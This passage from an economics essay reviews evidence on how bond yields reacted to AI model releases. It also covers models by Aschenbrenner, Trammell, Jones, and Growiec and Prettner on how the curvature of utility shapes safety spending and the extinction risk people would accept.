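| 2 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.3 |

The totals assume that no fall reversed later, which is probably too strong an assumption. Still, if σ were 1 or more, investors who started with an ordinary expectation of about 2% growth would now expect the economy to shrink. A high IES is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that investors simply became pessimistic about growth.

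Investors may instead have come to think that extinction or unlimited abundance was less likely. Their yearly probability of either outcome would then have fallen by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points in total, whatever the IES. They would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% and lower it as AI improved, which seems strange. This also can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio between the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed. Extinction or abundance would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in the probability of either outcome should leave that ratio the same.

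These data give little support to precautionary saving either. If investors had become less certain about long-run growth, rates for distant years should have fallen more than rates for nearer ones. Instead, rates for all years from the tenth onwards fell by about the same amount.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

The falls make more sense if investors think that AI will bring growth but that its gains will be unevenly shared, as in Maresca's 2026 model. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) offers some indirect support. He found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, possibly because closed models concentrate the gains in a few companies and open ones spread them more widely. However, when Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main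 models were open-weight, yields still fell around good news, though the result was less statistically significant.

Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a savings glut. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others, so if AI makes them richer, total saving rises and rates fall, even if no one becomes poorer.

AI might also make government debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 post in the newsletter The Two Cents, that faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. Investors would then worry less about the government's finances and accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should fall when a good model comes out. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in five-year insurance contracts, although five-year yields did fall.

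Monetary policy could have a similar effect. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI will lower production costs and hold down inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch explain that on this view the Fed could keep real rates low for some time without overheating the economy. Investors who believe this would expect lower rates after good news about AI.

### The rise in long-run rates since 2020

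Although yields fell around AI releases, real rates rose overall. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the long-run real rate, the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. To find out whether AI news was responsible, they used four models of bond prices to estimate the long-run rate for every day, then added up its changes in three-day windows around AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in those windows, so the rise happened on other days.

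News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle. Three-day windows probably miss much of the reaction to AI, since Andrews and Farboodi found yields falling up to three weeks before a release. Investors can also change their minds about AI when no lab releases anything. But a wider window would probably have made the measured effect of AI more negative.

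The 30-year real yield rose by a similar amount, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to the 2.75% that Halperin discussed. If AI had caused all of that rise, the rule of thumb from the original argument would imply a yearly probability of transformative AI of only about 1%.

Spending on AI suggests much higher expectations of growth. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter (2026) reason that technology companies must expect at least to break even on their AI investment, and infer from its size a near-term rise in productivity by a factor of about 2.7. If everyone were certain that consumption would also rise 2.7-fold within 30 years, on top of normal growth, the 30-year real yield should be 3.3 percentage points higher with σ = 1 and 6.6 points higher with σ = 0.5. Either the companies are far more optimistic than bond investors, or bond investors don't expect their own consumption to keep up with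 productivity.

The Minneapolis Fed explains why borrowing for the investment boom has not pushed rates up much. Data centres compete with housing for construction materials and money, so total investment has hardly risen. The technology sector also makes up about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and real rates depend more on consumption growth than on output growth.

### Whether markets are simply wrong

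Bond investors may have underestimated AI. Andrews and Farboodi report that by the autumn of 2023, forecasters on Metaculus consistently put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. That confidence is hard to see in bond yields. But the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, while bond yields depend on consumption in the whole economy, so an investor could agree with the forecasters and still have good reason to expect ordinary growth for years.

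Even investors who thought the market was wrong might not correct it. A bet against bonds offers little to someone who expects extinction. The forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that it also offers little to someone who expects a boom, because they would be so rich by the time the bet paid that the money would hardly matter. The IES determines how much the extra money would still matter. For someone 13.8 times richer, a bet at even odds that pays out only after the boom would have to return about $14 for every dollar risked if σ is 1, and about $190 if σ is 0.5. The post estimates that tens of millions of people would have to spend more now before interest rates moved.

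However, bond investors do seem to be paying attention to AI. If Andrews and Farboodi's results are not due to chance, yields react to new AI models within weeks, and more strongly when the news is good. This weakens the claim, made by one reader of the original post in 2023, that almost no traders are thinking about AI. Traders could still be wrong about how much AI will change.

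## The case that a richer society will pay for its own survival

The curvature γ affects bond prices through how people trade consumption now for consumption later. It also affects how much consumption they will give up to stay alive. As people get richer, giving up a luxury reduces their wellbeing less, and they have a better life to lose. Several economists have asked whether this is enough to make a growing economy safe. With the standard utility function, the answer often depends on whether γ is above 1, or equivalently, whether the IES is below 1.

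### What a year of life is worth

Let C = 1 be the level of consumption at which life is just worth living, so that u(1) = 0, the same as being dead. A year of life at a higher C is then worth u(C). Dividing by marginal utility converts this into units of consumption, and dividing by C converts it into years of consumption:

u(C) / (u′(C)C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ − 1)

At γ = 1 the ratio is ln C. The table shows how it grows with consumption:

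| γ | C = 5 | C = 10 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 99 |

If γ is below 1, the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5. People with a γ of 0.5 will therefore not give up more than about 2% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year of life, however rich they become. If γ is 1 or above, the ratio has no upper limit. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts it at about 6 for the average American today, based on about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for yearly consumption.

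### Aschenbrenner's first model

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this idea to the survival of humanity. In his model, people work or do research in one of two sectors. One makes consumption goods, and the other makes safety goods, such as laboratory protection that keeps engineered viruses from escaping. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods and δ̄ is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε%, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by β%. A planner divides people between the sectors to maximise the discounted wellbeing of a typical person, with no special concern for the distant future.

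If ε is below β, growth makes the world safer even when the share of resources going to safety never changes. Safety goods outgrow consumption only if

γ > 1 + (β − ε)(1 + 1/k)

where k is the long-run growth in output per person that each percentage point of population growth brings, through more researchers and more ideas. Aschenbrenner takes k to be between 0.5 and 2. If β exceeds ε by 0.1, γ then has to be above a threshold of 1.15 to 1.3. Below it, the planner gradually moves people from safety to consumption, but the hazard still falls towards zero and humanity may survive.

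If ε equals β, the threshold for γ is 1. When γ is above 1, the safety sector outgrows the consumption sector and the hazard falls towards zero. When γ is 1 or below, both sectors grow at the same rate and the hazard stays constant, so a catastrophe is certain eventually.

If ε is somewhat above β, growth is dangerous, and the planner moves nearly everyone into safety work whatever γ is. Safety always grows faster than consumption, but the gap is large enough for the hazard to fall to zero only if γ is above 1. If ε is so high that (ε − β)/β exceeds k, population growth raises the risk faster than safety research can lower it, and no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

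Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably greater than β, because the risk seems to have risen over the past century even though the share of spending that goes to safety has not fallen. He had no good data on safety spending, so he based the claim about its share on the fact that efforts such as nuclear disarmament and AI safety research did not exist a century or two ago.

### Why survival requires γ above 1

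Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a rewritten *Existential Risk and Growth*, made the model much simpler. Technology A grows at a constant rate g and allows consumption of up to A. The planner chooses the share x that people actually consume, so C = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous production. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

Here α measures how much technology adds to the hazard (it is not the risk aversion parameter from the previous section). Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1. Society can then reduce the hazard by holding consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety.

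While people are poor, the planner sets x to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later, x falls below 1, and the planner keeps two effects in balance. Consuming 1% more adds wellbeing in proportion to C × u′(C), which is C^(1−γ). It also raises the hazard by β%, at a cost in proportion to βδV, where V is the expected discounted value of civilisation's future. Setting the two equal gives

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βV)

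If γ is above 1, wellbeing in any year cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1), so V cannot exceed 1/(ρ(γ − 1)). V levels off while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard falls exponentially. The total risk over all future years is then finite, which leaves some chance of lasting survival. If γ is below 1, V grows at the same rate as C^(1−γ), so the two cancel and the hazard settles at a constant. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. This is too slow to allow lasting survival, because the sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite.

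We find the speed by substituting x = C/A into the hazard function. When γ is above 1, consumption grows in the long run at g(β − α)/(β + γ − 1), and the hazard falls at γ − 1 times that rate. The next table uses g = 2%, ρ = 2%, α = 1 and β = 2. Its last column gives the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe if the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and changes at its long-run rate.

| γ | σ | Consumption growth | Hazard in the long run | Chance of lasting survival |
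|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1% | stays near 0.5% a year | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1% | stays near 0.2% a year | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | falls as 1/t | 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.95% | falls by 0.1% a year | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.8% | falls by 0.4% a year | 78% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67% | falls by 0.67% a year | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.18% | falls by 1.6% a year | 94% |

In every row, the share of output that society gives up for safety rises towards 100%. The consumed share shrinks by 1% a year with γ = 0.8 and by 1.2% with γ = 1.5. Catastrophe is certain in the first case and survival is probable in the second, because a society with γ = 0.8 spends only enough to stop the danger from its technology growing, not enough to reduce it. Above the threshold of γ = 1, the chance of survival starts close to zero and rises steadily with γ.

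Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation uses γ = 1.5 and a current hazard of about 0.1% a year. The hazard rises for roughly another 25 years before falling, and the chance of lasting survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would spend less time at dangerous levels of technology. Permanent stagnation would reduce the chance of survival to zero, because the hazard would never fall.

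### How much extinction risk a planner would accept

A society that could use AI to grow faster may have to decide whether the extra consumption is worth some risk of extinction. In Jones's first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth it as long as 1% times the value-of-life ratio is below 10%, so the planner stops when the ratio has risen from 6 to 10.

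With γ = 1, the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the accumulated risk is 2%. But if each year of AI carried a 2% risk, the planner would stop at a ratio of 5. The ratio is already above 5, so the planner would never start for any of these values of γ.

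Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner accepts. Jones does not report a result for γ = 1.5, so that row is calculated from his formula.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
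| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth, because wellbeing is already near its upper limit. Longer lives are worth much more, since an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing.

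Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a far stronger effect of γ. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% with 30% growth after AI has taken over the main decisions in the economy. The AI might turn out to be misaligned, in which case everyone dies immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk of this if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

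Most of the gap between these numbers and Jones's comes from the assumed value of life. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need for life to be just worth living. A year of life would then be worth about 11 years of consumption if γ is 1, but 47,000 years if γ is 2. Using their formula with Jones's ratio of 6 gives much higher figures:

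| γ | Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The accepted risk still falls as γ rises, but by a factor of about 7 instead of about 40,000.

Both papers probably overstate how much risk people would accept, for a reason unrelated to γ. Jones's planner treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while many people would consider extinction much worse.

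### Which evidence about γ is relevant

In Jones's first model, all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year. γ still determines how much risk the planner accepts, so the argument depends on how fast marginal utility falls and not on a wish for smooth consumption. An estimate of the IES is therefore evidence about safety spending only if γ governs both, as it does in the standard utility function. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the link between how people smooth consumption and how cautious they are about extinction is uncertain.

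The evidence for γ above 1 is weaker than these papers suggest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Hall's work on consumption and interest rates, but it measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. They also cite Chetty's study of working hours, which is more relevant because it measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. Chetty's average estimates of γ were below 1, although his upper bound was above it.

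The value people place on their lives is also evidence about γ. If γ is below 1, the ratio of the value of a year of life to annual consumption cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a ratio of 6 requires a γ of at least 0.83. This assumes, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, that life stops being worth living at some positive level of consumption. A ratio of 6 therefore makes values such as 0.5 implausible, but it doesn't show that γ is above 1. Better evidence would come from how much more people pay for safety as they grow richer. If γ is 2 and the ratio is 6, doubling consumption raises the ratio to 13 and the value of a year of life more than fourfold. If γ is 0.9, the value of a year of life only a little more than doubles. Even if γ is high today, it might not stay high, because new goods could keep marginal utility from falling as quickly.

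### If policy is not optimal

In all these models, a planner weighs costs and benefits for everyone. Carl Shulman objected that this assumes away most of the problem. A planner for the whole world would never build nuclear weapons, but countries build them because they fear defeat by a rival. Getting richer does not remove that fear, so rich countries may still take risks with AI for the same reason.

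A defender of the model replied that impatience is a bigger problem than rivalry. Americans might pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk if they cared equally about people in other countries, but they would pay many orders of magnitude more if they cared equally about future generations. The model already includes impatience through the discount rate. Shulman answered that caring more about the future could also make rivalry worse, since each side would have more to gain from controlling it.

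Poor policy can matter more than the exact value of γ. If decision-makers in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation gave humanity's survival only a tenth of its value, the hazard would still eventually fall at the same rate, as long as γ is above 1. But society would start spending on safety about 80 years later, and the hazard would peak at about 0.9% a year instead of just under 0.2%. By a rough calculation, the chance of lasting survival would drop from 65% to about 10%.

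Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their results. In one of their examples, safety improves on a fixed timetable however fast technology advances, so speeding up technology can make catastrophe certain where survival had been possible. They conclude that slowing technology reduces the total risk only if policy fails badly enough and for long enough.

### Risk from developing technology

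The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to Aschenbrenner's first model. The model ties risk to consumption, but Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks come from the growth of technology, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. But the newer model still assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, whereas training a new AI system might be dangerous mainly while it is happening, as in Jones's models.

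They therefore also consider a hazard that rises with the speed of technological progress, with an exponent ζ. If ζ is 1 and safety policy never changes, speed makes no difference to the total risk, because each new technology carries the same danger whether it arrives early or late. Once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration reduces the total risk if

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2, this limit is 3 for γ = 2 but only 1.2 for γ = 10. A higher γ makes humanity more likely to survive steady growth, but it also makes speeding up more likely to add to the risk. When γ is very high, any cut in consumption quickly becomes painful, so the planner reacts less to the extra danger. If progress is the only source of danger, stopping it completely is safest.

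In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask instead which growth rate minimises total risk. They argue that once any risky technology exists, stopping growth is no longer perfectly safe, because progress can bring technical solutions and the wealth to pay for safety. The safest growth rate is therefore usually above zero, and could be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk, but above it society has to choose between more consumption and less risk. This claim is more cautious than the 2024 result for dangers that come from having technology, where faster growth always reduced total risk under optimal policy. Growiec and Prettner describe a 2025 version in which survival still requires the consumed share of output to fall towards zero fast enough.

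The short timescale of AI risk limits how much this matters. One reader of the forum post noticed that Aschenbrenner's graphs span many centuries, while people who worry about AI usually expect the danger within 20 to 100 years. If the hazard starts at 0.2% a year, the risk over the next century is 18% when the hazard stays constant, as with γ = 0.8, and 15% when it falls by 0.4% a year, as with γ = 1.5. Faster growth would widen the gap, because the hazard falls at a rate proportional to g. At 30% growth and γ = 1.5, it would fall by 6% a year. But until the planner starts to spend on safety, the hazard would rise by 30% a year, so a ten-year delay would multiply it by 20.
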